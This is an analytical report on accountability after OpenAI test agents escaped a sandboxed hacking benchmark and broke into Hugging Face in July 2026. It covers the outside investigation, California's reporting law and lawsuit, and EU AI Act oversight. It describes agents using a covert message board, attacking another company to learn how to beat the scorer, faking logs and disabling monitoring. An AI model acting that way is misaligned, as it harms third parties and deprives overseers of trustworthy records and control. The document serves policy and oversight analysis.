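Most of the findings in the Belfer Center study concerned harm that a model might do, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models harmed another company. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and was running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could hack. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got online. Between 11 and 13 July, without being told to, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took login credentials, source code and some private data.

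OpenAI later published its own report on the incident and invited a small outside team to write another.

### Who learned what, and when

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there had been forbidden internet access |
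| 27 June | OpenAI's security responders | Agents on an ExploitGym test were using internal software as a message board |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had gained administrator control of that software |
| 16 July | The public, from Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | There was unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
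| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face, from each other | They were probably investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | The public, from OpenAI | OpenAI's models were responsible |

When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it did not yet know which model the attacker had used, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. By then, Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

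The entry for 27 June is probably the most awkward for OpenAI. Two weeks before the attack, its responders had linked the message board to the test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the 5 July incident were unaware of the message board, and the tests resumed on 7 July. It described the June alert briefly in the body of its report, but left it out of the table of key events at the end and the blog post it published the same day.

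The two documents also differ on how much OpenAI was at fault. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have" instead, which comes closer to admitting a mistake.

### Five weeks of statements

OpenAI made its first statement a day after connecting the two investigations. In it, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It also said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

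Others in the industry soon wanted more detail. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, saying the company was still investigating. The next day a spokesperson promised a technical report but gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had praised OpenAI's collaboration when OpenAI admitted responsibility. On 25 July he publicly called for "radical transparency". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that he had met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence.

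On 28 July OpenAI corrected its description of the pre-release model, now calling it an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. On 29 July it announced the outside investigation. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, its staff told the public about the message board and said that agents had been using such boards in training since May.

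In the July correction, OpenAI also wrote that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. Its August report said that another internal model, from the same family as its forthcoming Astra, had helped to break into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The July statement was still accurate because it covered only Hugging Face, and OpenAI may not have known the rest at the time. But someone able to question OpenAI could have asked about its own systems, while readers had to wait for its next statement.

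### What the outsiders added

OpenAI's technical report covers the longer period, from the first misuse of its software in the spring to its plans for preventing another incident. The company wrote that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, had validated key findings. But it had hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, an arrangement that can make an expert's work legally privileged. The report also doesn't separate CrowdStrike's conclusions from OpenAI's, so readers cannot tell whether the advisers disagreed with anything.

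The outside team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrated on what the agents did and why. The team found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had given no number in its report. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible. OpenAI confirmed the new figure to the newspaper.

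The team also corrected OpenAI's explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. On 21 July OpenAI had written that all the evidence pointed to models intent on finding a solution to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. In its August blog post OpenAI acknowledged that many agents already had the right answers, but its technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions.

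Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. The team also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human. It found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

The two reports seem to conflict on whether agents succeeded in falsifying their logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked the recorded results of some of their own commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined. All the fakes they noticed were small tests. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts at manipulation it had observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". It may have been referring to attempts to rewrite earlier entries, which Wijk and colleagues did not see succeed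 either. The discrepancy matters because investigators and automatic monitors both rely on these records. But Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit, so both statements appeared on the same day without an explanation.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared OpenAI's report with the post-mortem Hugging Face released on 29 July. Hugging Face's post-mortem was a few pages shorter but included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report was almost all text.

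### What OpenAI let the team investigate

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents like this one. The Decoder's summary of the proposal lets readers compare what METR thought a thorough investigation needed with what this team received.

| METR's proposal | The team's terms |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
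| See complete transcripts | Eventually saw about 1,300, which covered most of the relevant activity |
| Interview staff | Spoke to nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Judge whether the planned remedies would address the causes | Out of scope |
| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | Spent six days on OpenAI's premises |

OpenAI told the team that it had also withdrawn the internal model from its own researchers, so it had not singled out the visitors. METR had also said a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

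OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose these dates because agents first gained administrator access to its internal software on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The team's evidence supported the end date, but verifying the claim about 26 June was outside the investigation's scope. The period excluded the warning signs in May and the six days after the attack on Hugging Face, when agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

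The agreement listed seven questions on matters such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. This was reasonable, because many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended. The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked, and how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation.

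The team was therefore investigating the agents' conduct, not the company's. It could investigate why an agent had joined the attack, but not why the staff on call had let the test continue on 27 June. It also could not assess OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI was the actor that owed an account, but the agreement excluded most of the decisions OpenAI had to account for.

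### How the questions changed the evidence

Within these limits, the team's persistence made a large difference. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It supplied about 80 transcripts it had selected, and about 200 more when the team asked for broader data. In their first draft, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data was.

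On 3 August the investigators proposed a wider set of data but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI accepted, saying that the full set would take substantial time to assemble, and invited them back to ask about the existing data. During the second visit they randomly sampled 100 messages from the message board and tried to trace each one to the agent that had written it. Of the 15 that related to the attack, they could find the author of only three in their transcripts. They reported that they were probably seeing a minority of the activity.

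OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample, estimated the share at roughly 30%, and invited the team back again to examine nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team had already seen. The final collection covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the week of the attack. The team discovered the faked records only on this third visit. If it had accepted the first selection, its report would have been much less accurate, and readers could not have known.

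### Who controlled the text

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the team could publish the general scope and terms of its work, but the company could redact anything else that was not already public. The report doesn't mention a veto. However, most of its contents were new, so OpenAI could have redacted most of the findings.

OpenAI used the power more sparingly. The team's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The team paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the internal model. The authors stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

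OpenAI sent feedback or redactions on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August. In response, the authors corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR had said that it did not soften the tone of its 2025 review of Anthropic, but it gave no such assurance for this report. The authors acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims.

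OpenAI also saw the team's drafts, which informed its own report, but the team did not see OpenAI's drafts. If it had, the two sides could have resolved or explained the conflict over the faked records.

### Investigating OpenAI's models with OpenAI's model

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000. In *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) presented this dependence as a weakness that the researchers themselves had warned about.

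The model missed a large amount of data when preparing one early chart, and it once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

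The investigators pointed out that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. But OpenAI had set that time limit. With several months, a team could have checked far more by hand, or compared the results with those of another company's model.

### Whether a limited inquiry was worth having

The investigation's title described it as independent, as did OpenAI's blog post. Critics objected that OpenAI itself had chosen the period it covered, agreed the questions, supplied the evidence and edited the text, and would decide whether to invite anyone to investigate next time. They thought OpenAI had gained credit for facing an independent inquiry without being scrutinized as closely as such an inquiry would require.

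The critics seem right about the inquiry as a whole. The authors formed their own conclusions about the agents, and there is no sign that OpenAI dictated them. But they had agreed not to ask some questions, and their independence cannot make up for that. Readers have only OpenAI's account of whether it handled the warnings of May and June competently.

Even so, without this inquiry the public would have had no reliable figure for the number of attackers, a less accurate explanation of their motive, and no outside evidence about the faked records. The team published its terms in unusual detail, so readers could judge what was missing. OpenAI's researchers answered questions during a busy period, and the company twice supplied better data after criticism of the data it had chosen. If METR had insisted on the full access it proposed, OpenAI could have refused and published its report alone.

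This argument justifies accepting the invitation, but not treating the result as a substitute for a broader inquiry. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found the outsiders' report far more revealing than OpenAI's. He complained that OpenAI had mostly failed to answer the questions people most wanted answered, and had reflected little on its decision-making and safety culture. The outsiders could not fill that gap because their agreement excluded most of those subjects.

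### Who could ask the next question

After publication, Wijk and colleagues would have needed another invitation to examine more data. They had run out of time to resolve several points. For example, they learned late in the investigation that the agents had planned an ambitious final experiment on the scorer, and they never found out how it ended.

OpenAI could choose which of journalists' questions to answer. It confirmed the number of attackers to the Washington Examiner. When Forlini asked about the exact prompt that researchers had given the agents, which OpenAI had left out of its report, the company did not respond. The outside team had summarised the instructions but not printed them.

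Hugging Face was in a stronger position, since it had its own records of the attack and OpenAI needed its cooperation. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem and gave it access to a programme for cyber defenders. But the two companies were business partners. A victim also mainly needs to know how to secure its own systems, so Hugging Face had less reason to investigate how OpenAI's managers handled an alert in June.

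OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed federal lawmakers about the breach. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the investigation, and OpenAI said it was still reviewing its response to the early signals. The committee could presumably demand answers that outsiders lacked, but it is part of OpenAI and did not have to share them. Outsiders needed legal powers to compel answers, and California has tried to use such powers through a subpoena and a lawsuit.

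## California's subpoena and lawsuit against OpenAI

California's SB 53 began requiring developers to report serious AI incidents to the state more than six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead used older, broader legal powers to demand information from OpenAI and then to sue it.

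### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, two of which depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

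| Kind of incident | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, causing death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no reported damage near $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but no reported death or injury |
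| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The state's conclusion is easy to defend for the first three kinds, which require actual harm, but the fourth does not require harm. Agents had faked the results of some of their own commands, and they attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how to get past the scorer. OpenAI could reply that this happened during a hacking test with safeguards switched off. But the exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI designed that test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI itself.

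The remaining condition is that the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had asked for, which seems to be some evidence of this. A sceptic could answer that stealing credentials from one company is very far from causing a billion dollars of damage. The developer makes this judgement first, because the developer decides whether to file a report. Officials need the facts to challenge that judgement, and the evidence of faked records became public only on 26 August.

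Another disclosure OpenAI made in October may fit the fourth kind better, because it involved agents in ordinary internal use rather than a test designed to elicit deception. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI had discovered these agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether OpenAI had to report the discovery would still depend on whether the agents had used deception and how much danger this revealed.

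San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* pointed to this gap when the Act was newly signed, in a passage headed "Hacking of code: no harm, no need to report". The Act is also inconsistent. Its whistleblower chapter counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if it damages property, even if nobody is hurt, but the company would not have to report such a theft to the state unless the damage was catastrophic.

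### What happens to a report

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and the public can file reports confidentially.

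The form must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) noted that even the legislature and the governor may receive redacted versions.

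The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. It will instead get an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. So few companies build frontier models that a summary of one or two incidents would either identify the developer or be too vague to be useful.

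The Act's penalties also apply to a large developer that fails to report an incident. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but they don't appear in the penalty clause.

If the attack on Hugging Face had qualified as a reportable incident, and OpenAI had discovered it on 20 July, when the two companies connected their investigations, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August. By then OpenAI had already published more than the form requires, so the state would have learned little about this attack from a wider definition. The state did not know, for example, why OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. The Act gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to ask such a question, and OpenAI would have had no duty under the Act to answer it.

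A developer meets a duty to file by sending a document on time. A duty to answer continues after that, because an official can read the document and ask about whatever is missing. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report", but it doesn't have to. OpenAI's account of the attack changed several times in five weeks, so the first report could have been badly out of date.

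A duty to file is more valuable when the public does not know about an incident. Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, relayed a Reuters report in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local added that models at Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that SB 53 covered none of these incidents. Under a broader duty, California could have learned about the German website months before the press reported it.

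### New York's shorter deadline

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on incident reporting by frontier developers, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred. If OpenAI had determined on 20 July that an incident had occurred, its report would have been due on 23 July, twelve days before California's deadline.

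For the Hugging Face attack, the definition of a covered event matters more than the deadline. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack would probably have qualified, because the bill didn't require anyone to be hurt. But Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to SB 53, so New York gained a faster deadline and lost some of the bill's original breadth.

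### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 22 August, four days before publishing its technical report on the attack, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

OpenAI may have learned from the incident. It also had commercial reasons to prefer a new law that would bind its competitors equally over an investigation of OpenAI alone. The request came late, because the legislature had to pass bills by 31 August that year.

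A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only partly true of the incident clause. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology will make yearly recommendations about which models and developers the Act should cover. The Act does not require a review of the definition of "critical safety incident", so legislators would have to initiate any change to it themselves.

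Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed Newsom's 2024 veto of Wiener's more demanding bill, SB 1047. He told Pho that the veto was a mistake. Analysts for the California Assembly had described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" focused on transparency.

### From a letter to a subpoena

State attorneys general can investigate a company for deceiving consumers or breaking privacy law, even if no AI statute covers the event. On 4 August a coalition of them, including the Iowa Attorney General (2026), wrote to OpenAI stating that the company had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated. They demanded that it preserve relevant documents, protect employees who reported misconduct, and stop this kind of testing until it could show the tests were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins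 Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

A letter like this carries more weight than the British parliamentarians' letter to Google because its signatories, the attorneys general, can sue. But it is still a request, so it did not require OpenAI to stop testing.

California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to provide evidence, at the end of September. He had already announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* also describes the subpoena as part of a broader investigation of cybersecurity risks. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026),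 issued in August under the state's deceptive trade practices law, orders OpenAI to appear before the attorney general.

Bonta could ask about other incidents, earlier warnings and the decisions of OpenAI's managers. Unlike the team from METR and Redwood, he did not need OpenAI to agree to his questions.

### What Bonta alleges

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint at length. OpenAI disputes the complaint's allegations, and Bonta still has to prove them.

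OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without a description of each case, because an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and a group of agents that attacked another company might both count as a loss of control. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of these cases, since the law's clause on loss of control applies only when someone dies or is injured.

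Bonta alleges that OpenAI then "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He claims the company answered subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If he is right, OpenAI was less open with a government that could compel answers than with the outsiders it had invited, who eventually saw most of the relevant transcripts.

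A plausible reason for the difference is that the invited team could not fine or sue OpenAI, whereas anything the company gave Bonta might become evidence against it.

The rest of the case concerns OpenAI's conduct before and after the attack. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He also alleges that it ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their testing environment, and deceived the public about how safe its practices were. The invited team's scope largely excluded the warnings before the attack, so the lawsuit may produce the first outside judgement on how OpenAI handled them.

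### The legal basis and the possible penalties

The main claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the community. Neither Boone nor Smalley mentions a claim under SB 53. SB 53 does not prevent such a lawsuit, because it leaves the duties and remedies in other laws intact.

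The older laws can cover conduct that the legislature did not foresee in 2025, but they are less predictable. SB 53 lists reportable incidents, whereas a court would have to decide what counts as unfair when a company tests an AI model. Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law applies to the way companies make and sell products, so Bonta's second claim may be harder to win.

Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements by the number of people they reached. Bonta also wants the company to restore money that others lost and give up profits from the practices he calls dangerous. The remedy most likely to affect safety is a court order to change how OpenAI develops and tests its models,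 which no invited reviewer could impose.

### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He described OpenAI's response to the attack as "extensive and transparent", citing its technical report, the independent report, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

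The complaint that OpenAI was singled out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta had incidents too and a lawsuit against one company does not oblige the others to explain theirs. But the allegation that OpenAI withheld information from investigators concerns its own conduct, so being singled out is no defense against it. The two published reports do not settle whether OpenAI withheld information, since neither describes 80 losses of control.

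A defendant in California normally has 30 days after service to respond to a complaint, so OpenAI's first formal response was not due until mid-December. OpenAI can dispute the alleged facts or argue that, even if they are true, it broke no law.

### What compulsion adds

The four ways in which states have been able to seek information from OpenAI give them very different powers.

| Method | What OpenAI has to do | Whether officials can press for more | If OpenAI refuses |
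|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident report | Send a short statement, if the incident qualifies | They can ask, but the Act requires no reply | Up to $1 million per violation for not filing |
| Letter from attorneys general | Nothing, although destroying evidence would be risky | They can write again | An investigation or lawsuit may follow |
| Investigative subpoena | Provide the evidence demanded, subject to legal objections | Yes | A court can order it to comply and punish it for disobeying |
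| Lawsuit | Respond to the claims and take part in discovery | Yes, including under oath | The court can impose penalties during the case |

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand evidence from the other. Bonta's lawyers could require OpenAI to hand over internal messages and answer written questions, and they could question its employees under oath. OpenAI could refuse to answer a reporter's question, but in discovery it would have to answer if the judge overruled its objection.

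OpenAI could still resist a demand by arguing that it is too broad, exposes trade secrets or covers legally privileged material, perhaps including some of CrowdStrike's findings. A judge would decide such disputes, which is an improvement on a redaction policy that OpenAI writes and applies itself.

The alleged figure of 80 shows that compulsory questioning can reveal something even when the answers are poor. OpenAI had not told the public how often it lost control of its agents. Once Bonta's office had a number, it could ask about the individual cases and cite the number in a public complaint.

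### What compulsion costs

A lawsuit is slow. OpenAI published its technical report and the outside investigation less than seven weeks after the attack. Bonta filed his complaint four months after the attack, and a trial could take years. By then, OpenAI may have replaced every model involved and the procedures that failed.

Litigation also gives lawyers more influence over what a company says. An engineer answering METR's questions can speculate about a mistake or admit to being unsure, while a witness in a lawsuit has good reason to answer only the question asked. OpenAI could become more reluctant to invite outside investigators, whose findings its opponents could use in court.

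Bonta has used OpenAI's voluntary disclosures against the company. According to Boone, Bonta cited its October report that internal agents could disable monitoring, and a research report a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Developers may decide to publish less as a result. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by concealing problems, so staying silent carries a legal risk too. A court could reduce the incentive to hide problems by giving a company credit for prompt and complete disclosure.

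Enforcement also depends on officials finding out about incidents. ARI warned in 2025 that enforcing SB 53 would rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In this case, the victim and OpenAI both announced the attack, which gave Bonta a reason to investigate. He would have had far less information if the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems and the company had not disclosed it.

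Most of the evidence produced in discovery may not become public. Judges often let companies keep trade secrets and security details confidential, and they would have good reason to do so for descriptions of working cyberattacks. If the two sides settle before trial, a court could order OpenAI to change its practices without the public learning what happened in most of the 80 cases.

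## The European Union's AI Office as a forum

California's attorney general had to issue a subpoena to learn more about OpenAI's incidents than the company had published. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models routinely send their reasons for releasing a model to a regulator, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Office can ask follow-up questions, but outsiders see very little of the exchange.

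The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act describes these duties only briefly. The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the Code. Those that don't sign must show compliance another way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

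The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It has the same legal duties as the others, but it has not promised to meet the Code's deadlines or supply everything on the Code's lists.

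### What a signatory must send

The part of the Code reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to give the AI Office their full, unredacted safety framework within five business days of finalising it. The framework must set measurable risk levels, justify them, and estimate when the developer will have a model that reaches a higher risk level than any of its existing models. Whenever the developer changes the framework, it must record how and why.

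At least once a year, the developer must also check whether it has followed its framework and record any departures, with reasons. OpenAI denied that it had departed from its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, so it might have recorded no departure. But the AI Office could ask for the review and question OpenAI's interpretation of the framework.

The developer must submit the model report by the time it places the model on the EU market. In the report, it must justify in detail its view that the risks are acceptable, describe foreseeable conditions in which this justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to proceed. It must also supply all relevant test results, say how it prompted and equipped the model during testing, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

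The AI Office should therefore receive a full account of prompting, even if the public does not. Reed and colleagues found that all three public reports they compared lacked one.

The Code normally requires independent outside evaluators to test the model as well. A developer can go without them only if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. A reluctant developer might not search very hard, but it must justify the exception in its model report. If it did use outside evaluators, it must explain why it chose them and attach any available reports, as far as confidentiality agreements permit.

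After release, signatories must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days unless the circumstances are exceptional. METR had weaker protection in its March 2026 review of Anthropic, because the company could have vetoed the review.

### Incident reports that continue

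The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on what the model caused, directly or indirectly. It is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
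| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers the basic facts, including the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report analyses the root causes, including any failure of the developer's safeguards.

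If these rules covered the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's first report would have been due on 25 July 2026, five days after the two companies connected their investigations. The duty to report does not depend on a death or a billion-dollar loss, as it does under most of California's definition. The final report should also have covered the decision to let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, because the Code requires developers to report the factors that contributed to an incident.

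### From requesting documents to imposing a fine

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that the AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Legislators had amended the Act in July to postpone many rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but they did not postpone the Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

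The AI Office's mildest power is to request documents and other information. A developer that ignores a request, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine. The duty to respond to these requests is the clearest duty to answer in the EU system, because the AI Office chooses the questions.

The Commission can evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't watch what the evaluators do.

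The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object that an expert is not independent, but it does not choose the expert. The team that OpenAI invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack had no such powers.

The Commission can then require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, based on preliminary evidence of a violation.

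The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company may submit up to 50 pages, plus supporting evidence, and can ask to see the Commission's file. It can also challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, so the Commission has to justify its own conclusions too.

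### One model, from its report to a request

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has signed the Code and plans to release a model in the EU on 1 March 2027. It finalises a new framework on 15 February, the latest date the Code allows. On 10 June it learns that the model has carried out a serious cyberattack.

| Date | What Larkfield sends | What it owes the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February | Its framework | A written justification of its risk levels |
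| 1 March | Its model report | A written justification for the release |
| 15 June | Its first incident report | The facts |
| July | Its reply to a request for information | Answers to the AI Office's own questions |
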